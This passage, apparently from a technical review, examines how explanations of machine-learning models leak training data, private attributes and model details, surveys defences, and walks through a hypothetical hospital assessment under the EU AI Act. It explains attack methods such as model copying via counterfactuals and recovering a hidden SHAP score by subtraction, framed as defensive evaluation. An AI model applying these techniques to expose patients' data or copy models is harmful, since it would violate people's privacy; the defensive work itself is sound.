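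*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes that explanations of private models can't stand in for explanations of the same models trained without privacy. This is a problem for anyone who plans to deploy the ordinary model and explain it through a private one. It matters less to an organisation that deploys the private model, because that is the model it needs to explain.

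The guarantee holds against every attacker, including adaptive ones, but with a budget of 8 it is so weak that evidence of protection has to come from testing with actual attacks.

### Private explanations

*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) presents an explanation method that protects the records it uses. Like LIME, the method fits a simple linear formula to the model's decisions, but it uses decisions on existing records, which often come from the training data.

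The method fits the formula through repeated small corrections and adds random noise to each one. With $m$ records, a single record's influence on a correction is at most proportional to $1/m$, so a larger dataset needs less noise. For $n$ features and a budget of $\varepsilon$, the extra error in the explanation grows no faster than

$$\frac{\sqrt{n \log m}}{m\,\varepsilon}$$

Halving the budget therefore doubles the limit on the error, and so does quadrupling the number of features.

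Each explanation uses up some of the budget, because an attacker can combine several of them. The simplest calculation adds the amounts used, so 100 explanations at 0.1 each use at most 10. A finer calculation gives a lower total, but a busy service would still exhaust a small budget quickly.

Patel and colleagues use less of the privacy budget by reusing explanations already released. If two applicants are similar, the second explanation can start from the first and needs fewer corrections. They also stop early, because near the best formula the noisy corrections mostly go back and forth, using up budget with little improvement. The service can also build new explanations entirely from old ones, with no further loss of privacy.

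Adding noise to explanations protects records in the dataset against any sequence of queries, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting the queries. The guarantee does not cover the applicant whose decision the service explains, and Patel and colleagues leave model copying outside their scope. The noise makes explanations less accurate, and their quality fell further when the underlying model also had strong privacy protection.

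Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into a counterfactual generator. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this reduced how often copies trained with its output agreed with the target model, towards the level that attackers reached without counterfactuals. The private counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. Oksuz and colleagues mention no adaptive attacker in this test, and the defence doesn't stop someone from searching for the model's decision boundary with ordinary queries.

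Even small errors in a counterfactual can hurt an honest applicant. The lender's refused applicant needs to cut a debt from 25 to 20. If noise changes the advice to 22, the applicant repays 3 and gets another refusal. If it changes the advice to 18, the applicant repays 2 more than necessary.

### Hiding the person being explained

To protect that applicant, the service has to add noise that hides the applicant's own data. Local differential privacy does this by limiting how much a released explanation can reveal about which input produced it. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* suggests training the model normally and adding such noise to its explanations. The scale of the noise is $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between the explanations of two inputs.

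The hospital's model gave age a weight of 0.03 and compared each patient with an average age of 50. If patients are between 20 and 90, the attribution for age runs from −0.9 to 1.2, so $\Delta$ is 2.1. With a budget of 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 2.1, equivalent to an age difference of 70 years. Both an attacker and a doctor could learn very little from the attribution.

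With a budget of 10, the average error falls to 0.21, or seven years. The doctor and the attacker both get a rough idea of how much age mattered. A report with many features needs more noise because the scores share one budget. If the service draws new noise for every request, an attacker can cut the typical error by 90% by averaging 100 answers, unless the service counts every answer against the same budget.

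*XRand* (2022) also applies local differential privacy to explanations. Oksuz and colleagues note that the published tests covered only attackers who plant a backdoor and use explanations to choose which features its trigger should change, not copying, membership inference or reconstruction. They also describe work by Allana and Dara, who added noise to feature attributions and measured how well attackers could infer sensitive attributes, how faithful the explanations remained, and how well the model performed. Measuring these together shows whether a defence removes the information an attacker needs or just makes the explanation useless.

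### Clipping, masking and noise

Some defences alter explanations without a formal privacy guarantee. Suppose an explanation gives five features the scores 9, −4, 2, 0.3 and −0.2. Clipping limits extreme scores, so a maximum of 5 reduces the first score to 5. Masking sets weak scores, here the last two, to zero. Noise then moves every score slightly, perhaps to 5.2, −4.1, 1.7, 0.1 and −0.1. Extreme scores and small regular patterns can both help an attacker recognise training records. Clipping removes the extreme scores, while masking and noise obscure the small patterns. These changes also prevent the reader from seeing that the first feature mattered more than twice as much as the second.

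Ben Hmida and colleagues applied these steps to five explanation methods that have no adjustable settings. For the other ten methods in DeepLeak, they searched for settings that leaked less, such as larger image regions for SHAP. They report that the defences reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. The table compares some of their results with private training, using the share of members that the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

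| Explanation method and dataset | No defence | DeepLeak's defence | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SHAP, GTSRB | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Integrated Gradients, GTSRB | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |
| Anchors, GTSRB | 80.8% | 0.0% | 67.4% |

Neither approach was always better. Surprisingly, private training seems to have made Anchors leak more on CIFAR-100, possibly because the attack had partly learned to tell two kinds of image apart, which private training does not prevent.

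The 3.3% figure is weak evidence of whether people can still use the explanations, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by stability. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative. The researchers also tried a measure of faithfulness, but its values varied too widely between methods.

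In the traffic-sign tests, masking alone removed all measured leakage from saliency maps but made them 114% more sensitive to small changes. Noise alone made the maps 88% less sensitive, which counted as a large gain in usefulness even though random noise contains no information about the model. The 3.3% figure averages only the eight results, out of 45, in which stability got worse. Stability improved in almost all the others.

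The defence may also be weaker against other attacks. The search for good settings used the same attack that measured the leakage, so it selected settings that worked against that attack. The main experiments did not include an attacker who adapted to the defence, for example by averaging repeated answers.

### Altered explanations and copying

Altering explanations to hide training records may do little to prevent someone from copying the model. Yan and colleagues tested a defence that slightly shifts the values in an explanation, using a technique borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this defence changed the copied model's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on house-number images and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Even if an explanation looks different to a person, someone copying the model can still use it to learn roughly which parts of an image matter.

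The effect may be small partly because the explanations added little to the copy's accuracy. If they had raised it by one point, even removing them entirely could lower it by only one point. A fair test would compare copies made with the original explanations, with altered explanations and with none. Oksuz and colleagues also note that this defence doesn't automatically prevent recovery by an adaptive attacker.

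Another approach is to choose which true statements to release. Faithful Defense, by Zhong and colleagues, gives logical explanations that remain accurate but reveal less about the decision boundary. The lender might say that it refuses anyone with an income below 55 and a debt above 24. This accurately explains the refusal without giving a point on the boundary, but it also doesn't tell the applicant how much debt to repay. Oksuz and colleagues describe the method as a defence against copying that protects neither training records nor the person receiving the decision. They don't mention an adaptive test.

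Language-model developers face a similar choice when they rewrite reasoning traces to hinder distillation.

### Protecting predictions but not explanations

MemGuard is a defence against membership inference that slightly changes a model's confidence scores to confuse the attacker. It doesn't change the explanations, so it neither reduces their quality nor protects them. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attacks of Liu and colleagues, which used LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad explanations, still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against a model with MemGuard.

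This test was useful because the attackers used information that MemGuard wasn't designed to protect. Oksuz and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to the unprotected explanations. But to find out how much the explanations contributed, researchers would also need to run the attack against MemGuard without using explanations.

A service that hides every detail of its explanations can still leak information through its scores, as Proofpoint's email filter did.

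### Query limits

Query limits restrict how often someone can use a service. They don't change the explanations, so a user who needs only a few loses nothing. But the limits may stop an applicant from exploring many ways to reverse a refusal.

How well query limits work depends on how many queries an attack needs. Suppose a service allows each account 50 queries a day. MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to copy an image classifier, which would take one account about 137 years. AUTOLYCUS needed 100 queries to copy a logistic regression model, which would take two days. An attacker who receives exact gradients from a logistic regression model needs only one query, so any limit that leaves the service usable would fail to stop the attack.

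Attackers can also open more accounts. A thousand accounts would finish the MEGEX attack in 50 days. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, about 24,000 accounts were used for 16 million exchanges, fewer than 700 each on average. A service can make this harder by checking its users' identities, but that adds cost and requires collecting more personal data.

Some services look for suspicious query patterns as well as large numbers of queries. PRADA, for example, is designed to detect queries from someone copying a model. Aïvodji and colleagues warned that an attack using a small number of counterfactual queries can look like ordinary use, and that an attacker can spread queries over several identities. AUTOLYCUS reports that limits can slow copying. Neither finding came from a full test of an adaptive attacker against a deployed system, and Oksuz and colleagues describe the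 evidence for these defences as partial or indirect.

### Stored reports

Query limits don't protect a patient if someone steals their report from an archive or copies it from an email. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data, even when the prediction alone would reveal little.

Role-based access limits people to the information their work requires. At the hospital, a doctor might see the score for each feature and an administrator only the result. Encryption protects a report crossing a network or stored on a stolen disk, but not from someone allowed to open it. A log of who opened each report can help the hospital detect misuse afterward.

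Retention limits reduce how much a single breach exposes. If a hospital produces 100 explanation reports a day and deletes them after 90 days, a thief would find at most 9,000. Without deletion, there would be more than 180,000 after five years. But a patient who disputes a decision after six months might have no explanation to show an auditor.

These controls don't reduce the quality of explanations for people with access, but others lose some or all of the detail. Oksuz and colleagues classify them as proposals rather than tested defences against explanation attacks. The controls can't stop a patient from posting a report online or an attacker from deriving explanations from the service's answers.

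### Changing what the explanation describes

A moving-target defence keeps changing parts of a system so what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. Sánchez Collado tested one on intrusion detectors for Modbus TCP, an older industrial protocol that many substations still use. SHAP had shown that a random forest detector relied heavily on the device address in each message. An intruder with that explanation would know which field to forge. The defence gives each device a new random address for every connection, and a proxy translates it back so the equipment works as before.

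The random forest's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and a linear classifier's stayed at 100%. Accuracy fell much more for two detectors that learn what is normal without labelled attacks, from 87% to 47% for an isolation forest and from 48% to 26% for the other.

The average SHAP score of the address fell only from 0.021 to 0.019, and the address remained the most important feature, although the dissertation says in places that reliance on it collapsed. The score for payload length rose from 0.002 to 0.014, so the detector did draw on more of the message.

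When Sánchez Collado also attacked the detectors with inputs designed to evade them, the random forest's accuracy dropped to 13% and the linear classifier's to 0%. The dissertation's claim that the defence significantly improves robustness therefore holds at most for ordinary changes in traffic, not for deliberate evasion. The explanations lose no detail, but the proxy adds some delay and could become a single point of failure.

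### Certified and self-explaining models

Some methods make explanations more dependable but do not reduce what they reveal. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) addresses the problem that small changes to an image can alter its explanation. Its method adds random noise to many copies of the image, explains each copy and marks every pixel as important or unimportant. If a pixel gets the same mark in a large enough share of the copies, the method certifies that mark. Otherwise it leaves the pixel blank.

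A certified pixel keeps its mark for any change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $\tau$ is the required share of copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a distance using the normal distribution. $R$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, $\tau$ is 75% and colour values run from 0 to 1, $R$ is about 0.17. The example from the EXIAA attack lowered a colour value from 200 to 194 on the usual scale of 255, which is a change of about 0.024 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who changed just over 50 colour values by this amount would be outside the guarantee.

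Within that limit, the guarantee also covers adaptive attackers, with a small chance of error because the method uses a finite number of copies. It doesn't cover a dishonest developer or a backdoor. Each map omits the exact scores, has gaps where the method can't certify a pixel, and requires many explanations to produce. It also still discloses which parts of the image matter. An attacker planning an evasion might even prefer it, because the certified pixels are the ones whose importance is most reliable.

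Self-explaining models produce the explanation as part of the prediction. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, which selects small groups of features and compares them with typical patterns it has learned for each class. These comparisons determine both the prediction and the explanation. XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy on five security tasks, including malware and intrusion detection. It always gives the same explanation for the same model and input, and it produces explanations three to ten times faster on average than the methods it was compared with.

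This stability helps an analyst, who can rely on getting the same explanation each time, but it also means an attacker doesn't have to average noisy explanations. XSEC uses the same groups of features for every input, and features outside those groups hardly affect the prediction. An attacker who collected enough explanations could look for features that never appear in them and try changing those freely. Shreekumar and colleagues assessed the explanations for fidelity, sparsity, stability and speed, but none of these measures how much the explanations would help an attacker.

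## Assessing explanations before deployment

An organisation usually has to decide what its explanations will disclose before anyone has tried to misuse them. The law requires some disclosure and permits some secrecy, but leaves much of the decision to the organisations that build and use AI systems.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

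*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must give deployers instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe how the system can help explain its output. Article 13 doesn't require providers to give this information to the public.

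Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. It mentions interpretation tools but doesn't specify how a provider should test whether they reduce automation bias or make it worse.

Article 15 requires systems to withstand outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Although the article doesn't mention explanations, an attribution display added to satisfy Articles 13 and 14 changes what an attacker can learn. Security tests run without the display are therefore poor evidence that the finished system satisfies Article 15.

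Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could probably do this without releasing gradients or exact SHAP scores. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, the lender's explanation couldn't be too vague.

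The Article 86 right to an explanation has exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. So nobody could use the right to demand an explanation of the substation detector's output. Other EU or national laws can add further exceptions.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 13 to 15 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

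The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113, which sets the start dates, doesn't postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

### Trade secrets and redactions

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also gives people a right to information about automated decisions. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that this limits the practical effect of Article 86. But the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, so Article 86 does add to it where a person makes the final decision.

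In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered how this right affects trade secrets. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

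That information is close to a counterfactual, so it could also help someone copy the model. The Court ruled that a company can't withhold it just by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

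Official advice recognises the conflict but doesn't say how to measure it. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that making a system more interpretable can conflict with privacy. It suggests adapting descriptions to the reader's role, knowledge and skill. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The draft asks manufacturers to give users clear information about how a device works, and lists model inversion, poisoning and evasion among the security threats. Neither document tells developers to compare how well an attack works with and without explanations.

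### A hypothetical hospital tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use a tool that estimates, every hour, the chance that a patient on a ward will need intensive care within 12 hours. It uses 30 features, including pulse, oxygen level, blood tests and current medicines. It sounds an alarm if the chance reaches 20%. The supplier trained it on 40,000 past hospital stays and kept another 20,000 out of the training data. The proposed display shows a SHAP score for each feature.

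In the EU, the tool would probably count as a medical device under Annex I, so Articles 13 to 15 would apply from August 2028. Patients might have no right to an explanation, because Article 86 covers only Annex III systems. But Annex III includes emergency triage, so whether patients have that right could depend on how the hospital uses the tool. The hospital may therefore have to decide for itself what to tell patients.

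An organization can decide whether to deploy an explanation by combining established practices with newer proposals. Security teams routinely list possible attackers, and medical researchers routinely set success criteria in advance and compare randomly assigned groups. For this field, Oksuz and colleagues propose running matched attacks with and without an explanation, and attacking all of a system's outputs together. There is no agreed limit on how much an explanation may leak, and the limits here are invented.

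The hospital starts by listing every explanation and everyone who might read it, including people who might get it later.

| Explanation | First readers | Possible later readers |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly SHAP scores | Nurses and doctors | Anyone who opens or steals the medical record |
| Reasons for an alarm, in the patient's app | The patient | Family, or strangers if the patient posts a screenshot |
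| Detailed scores attached to fault reports | The supplier | The supplier's contractors |
| Monthly list of the most important features | The hospital's safety committee | Auditors and journalists |
| Small decision tree that imitates the tool | Readers of a research paper | Anyone, permanently |

The assessment also has to consider people who could work out an explanation themselves, for example by using a demonstration version on the supplier's website.

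The hospital then lists the possible harms. A patient's SHAP scores could reveal that they take medicine for HIV. Someone able to alter readings from a bedside monitor could learn which reading to change to stop an alarm. Explanations could also help a competitor copy the supplier's model or lead staff to make worse decisions. Membership inference would reveal only that a person had once stayed in the hospital, a fairly small harm.

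Before testing, the hospital decides how large an increase in each attack's success it would accept. If it waited for the results, it might be tempted to accept whatever it found.

### Matched attacks

To measure marginal leakage, the testers run each attack with the tool's risk estimate alone and again with the SHAP scores added. They spend the same amount of time tuning both versions. If they keep the best result from 20 random starting points for one version, they do the same for the other, because otherwise they could mistake a lucky result for leakage.

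These are hypothetical results.

| Attack | Measure of success | Estimate only | Estimate and SHAP scores | Largest increase allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify patients taking HIV medicine | Share found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2% | 61% | 2 points |
| Stop an alarm by changing one reading | Share of alarms stopped | 12% | 14% | 3 points |
| Identify training records | Share found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
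| Copy the model with 1,000 requests | Agreement on equal numbers of alarms and non-alarms | 84% | 87% | 5 points |

Only the attack that guesses who takes HIV medicine exceeds its limit. The testers don't measure this attack by overall accuracy, because if 2% of patients take the medicine, guessing that nobody does would be 98% accurate. The copying test uses equal numbers of alarms and non-alarms for the same reason.

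The testers also compare these results with the strongest known attacks that use only the estimate. If one of those attacks identified 0.4% of training records, the SHAP scores would add only 0.1 percentage points to what a capable attacker could already achieve.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend recording, for each request, how many numbers the service returns, how precise they are and how many alternative explanations it offers. They also recommend counting, where possible, how often the service runs its model internally. An attacker who pays per request cares about the number of requests, while a hospital watching for unusual computer use may notice the internal runs.

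### How many records to test

Membership tests at very low false-positive rates need many records. At a rate of 0.1%, testing 10,000 non-members gives about 10 false positives, while testing 1,000 gives about one, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

| Non-members tested | False positives seen | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
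| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |

With 1,000 non-members, the true rate could be more than five times as high as the estimate. Finding no false positives wouldn't settle the matter either. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none among $n$ non-members is $(1-r)^n$. For a rate of 0.1%, this falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 3,000:

$$(1-0.001)^{n} = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

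A test also needs enough members to give a clear result. In the hospital's test, the attack found 0.2% of members without SHAP scores and 0.5% with them. Among 10,000 members, that is 20 and 50 people. If these counts are independent, a rough 95% interval for the increase is 0.14 to 0.46 percentage points, which is below the limit of 0.5. Among 1,000 members, the same percentages are 2 and 5 people, and the interval is −0.2 to 0.8 points. That range includes the limit, so the smaller test couldn't show whether the tool met it.

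The hospital can use half of the 20,000 stays outside the training data to prepare the attacks and choose the thresholds, and the other half for the final test. A threshold chosen on the final test records might work well on them only by chance. The members and non-members should also come from the same years and wards. Otherwise, the attack might learn to tell old records from new ones.

Some patients may be much easier to identify than others, so Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report how leakage varies between records. This is difficult for small groups. If only 200 non-members have a rare disease, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean wrongly flagging 0.2 people. The hospital could test that group at a 5% rate, or 10 people, but it would learn less about attackers who make very few mistakes.

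### Attacking all the outputs together

An output that seems safe alone can leak information when an attacker combines it with others. The hospital might respond to the failed test by removing the SHAP score for HIV medicine from the patient's app. The app would then show the estimate and the other 29 scores without naming the medicine.

But SHAP scores add up to the difference between a patient's estimate and the average estimate. Suppose the average is 8% and this patient's estimate is 31%, a difference of 23 percentage points. If the 29 visible scores add up to 17, the hidden score must be 6:

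$$\phi_{\text{hidden}} = (31 - 8) - 17 = 6$$

If the medicine's score is about 6 for patients who take it and close to zero for others, anyone who can do this subtraction can identify who takes it.

An adaptive attacker would also adjust to further defences. If the app rounded every number to a whole percentage point, the rounding would typically shift the attacker's answer by about 1.6 points, so a hidden score of 6 would still stand out. Because the app updates every hour, the attacker could also average a day's answers, which would cut the typical error to about 0.3 points if the rounding errors vary independently from hour to hour.

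The app could instead name the three strongest reasons other than medicines, without numbers. The attacker could no longer do the subtraction, but the testers would have to run the attack again, because an attacker who saw a high estimate with only mild reasons might guess that something was missing.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing the prediction and each explanation, both separately and together. For the hospital, that means giving one attacker the estimate, the app's reasons, the monthly list and the published tree. The testers should also let this attacker make repeated requests and build a stand-in model.

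### Testing the staff

The hospital also has to test whether staff make better decisions with the explanations than without them. The test needs to include correct alarms, false alarms and cases where a patient deteriorates and the tool misses it.

The correct alarms matter because staff can ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a trial in Copenhagen where a model listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. In an earlier study, the model had recognised more cases than dispatchers, and faster. But in the trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with false alarms and poor training, though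 no study has tested the cause. Withholding explanations might therefore also make a system less safe.

Missed deteriorations matter because staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Karraz and Shahin (*MDEF-AI*, 2026) call this "AI Omission Trust". They argue that asking clinicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's advice may not help, because nothing prompts them to do so when there is no alert. Incident reports may also hide the problem by recording the missed diagnosis as the clinician's mistake. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often this happens.

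In a hypothetical trial, a hospital randomly assigns staff to work without an AI tool, with its estimates, or with its estimates and SHAP scores. The group without the tool is necessary because the tool's silence could reassure staff even if it gives no explanations.

| Staff response | No tool | Estimate only | Estimate and SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a deterioration that the tool detects | 65% | 78% | 86% |
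| Treated a stable patient as deteriorating when the tool gives a false alarm | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| Recognised a deterioration that the tool misses | 60% | 52% | 40% |

If the tool detects 90% of deteriorations, staff recognise about 75% overall when they see only the estimate and 81% when they also see the SHAP scores. But the SHAP scores made staff 12 percentage points worse at recognising the cases that the tool missed. Perhaps staff stopped looking when they saw a list of normal readings under a low estimate. The hospital could try showing SHAP scores only with alarms, which might keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

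This test would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in responses to false alarms, the hospital needs about 350 independent decisions in each group. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people follow alarms more readily than others. If each person judges four false alarms and the correlation between their decisions is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of

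$$1 + (4-1)\times 0.2 = 1.6$$

That comes to about 565 decisions, or 141 people, in each group. Few hospitals could run a study this large alone, so they might have to run one jointly or accept detecting only larger effects.

If a language model writes the reasons for an alarm, the hospital should also test how staff respond to false reasons. Fan and colleagues give the example of a clinical tool whose explanation templates are configured centrally, so an attacker who altered them could affect explanations throughout the hospital. The testers could show another group of staff persuasive reasons for false alarms and measure how many they accept.

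### Choosing what each reader receives

The test results let the hospital give different readers different amounts of detail.

| Reader | What they receive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ward staff | The three strongest reasons, only with alarms | Staff need to act quickly, and low estimates may reassure them too much |
| Doctors reviewing a case | All the SHAP scores, on request, with a log of who opened them | They already know the patient's medicines |
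| Patients | The main reasons except medicines, with a clinician available to explain | Other people may see the app |
| Outside auditors | All the scores and test results, on the hospital's computers | They need to look for errors that a summary could hide |
| The public | The tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits, but not the decision tree | The hospital couldn't recall a published copy |

Patients can still ask for more, and data protection law may entitle them to a copy of the scores in their record. Regulators can also get information that is withheld from the public. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the authority that supervises AI products, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

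These choices change the system, so the hospital has to repeat the tests they affect. Staff who did well with all 30 SHAP scores might do worse with only three reasons, and the auditors' access might create a new way for data to leak.

### Testing again after changes

A system can become less safe after deployment even if nobody changes its explanations. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of hidden weaknesses that build up in AI systems. They warn that changing data, model updates and feedback loops can let security failures cause safety failures, and vice versa. The measures they collected include monitoring for such changes.

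The hospital's tool could create a feedback loop when its warnings work. Suppose it warns staff that a patient is deteriorating, and they treat the patient in time. The record then shows a patient who never needed intensive care. If the supplier trains the next version on such records without accounting for the treatment, the tool may learn that similar patients are safe. The SHAP scores would then faithfully explain risk estimates that are too low.

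The hospital should repeat the relevant tests when the supplier retrains the model or changes the explanation method, when a new group gains access, when the patients change substantially, or when researchers publish a stronger attack. Even showing one more decimal place in the SHAP scores would make private values easier to recover, while leaving the model's accuracy unchanged. In the EU, a significant change to the tool's design could also bring an older version under the high-risk rules.

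### What to report

Oksuz and colleagues propose ten things researchers should report when testing attacks that use explanations. A hospital could use the same list to record its tests. The entries below describe the attack on HIV medicine.

| What to report | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| What needs protection, and what the attack produces | A patient's medicines; a guess about whether they take HIV medicine |
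| Knowledge of the model, separately from its output | The attacker knows the 30 features but not the model's internals; the output is an exact estimate |
| The explanation and how the attacker gets it | SHAP scores from another person's app or stolen record |
| The person requesting the explanation, the person it describes, and the attacker | The patient is both the requester and the person described; the attacker is someone else |
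| Other data, and how closely it matches | 10,000 stays from the same hospital and years |
| Requests, and internal runs of the model where relevant | No requests about the victim; 500 test requests, each with hundreds of internal runs |
| The same attack without the explanation | Finds 2% of patients who take the medicine |
| Suitable measures of success | Share found at a 1% false-positive rate: 61% with the scores |
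| Variation between records, types of model and types of data | Results by age group and ward; one model, with tables of patient data only |
| Defences tested, and what remains exposed | Removing the medicine's score failed; the revised app needs a new test, and stolen records still contain the scores |

Readers need the entry for other data to know which kind of attacker the 61% figure describes. An attacker with 10,000 records from the same hospital is unusually well informed, so the figure may overstate what a stranger could do, though a former employee might come close to it.

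The list doesn't cover staff decisions, so the hospital also needs to report how it chose the participants and cases, how often the tool was wrong, and separate results for correct and incorrect outputs. The report should include the limits the hospital set in advance, even if the tool exceeded them.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They are established practice in industries such as nuclear power and rail, and the health service in England has required them for health software. Using attacks on explanations as evidence in a safety case is much newer, and there is no standard way to do it.

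The hospital's main claim might be that the tool stays acceptably safe when ward staff, patients and auditors receive the chosen explanations. This claim depends on several narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence the hospital needs | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise deteriorations at least as well with the reasons as without them | A randomised test of the final display, including missed deteriorations | Staff may be more careful during a test |
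| The reasons hardly help anyone to stop an alarm | Matched attacks that change a patient's readings | Someone may invent a better attack |
| Controls on the detailed scores work | Attempts to open them without permission, and checks of the access logs | An authorised person could photograph a screen |
| The hospital will notice when its evidence goes out of date | Agreed reasons to retest, and a named person responsible | The supplier might not announce an update |

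The earlier tests don't support the first claim. They showed that full SHAP scores made staff worse at recognising deteriorations that the tool missed, and the hospital has not yet tested the revised display. The hospital can cite the tests as its reason for changing the display, but not as evidence that the change worked.

A failed attack is also limited evidence, because it shows only that particular testers did not succeed with the data and time they had. The hospital should therefore record how hard they tried and whether they knew about the defences. A successful attack is stronger evidence, because one working method disproves a claim that none exists. The hospital would then have to change the explanation, restrict who receives it or make a weaker claim.

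If explanations help both staff and attackers, the hospital can use the break-even calculation to compare the number of patients harmed with and without explanations. The calculation needs realistic estimates of how often attacks happen. A rise from 12% to 14% in the share of alarms that an attacker can stop may cause very few extra deaths if almost nobody can alter the monitors, but it would be serious if the monitors accepted readings from anyone on the hospital's network.

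An assessment needs to consider privacy separately, because better treatment for one patient doesn't compensate another whose HIV status becomes public. In a single overall score, a large improvement in staff decisions could mask that harm.

The safety case is itself a transparency measure, and publishing all of it could show attackers which methods came closest to working. The hospital could publish its claims, limits and overall results, and give the attack details only to regulators and auditors. It could also state what kind of material it removed and why, as SB 53 requires of AI developers.
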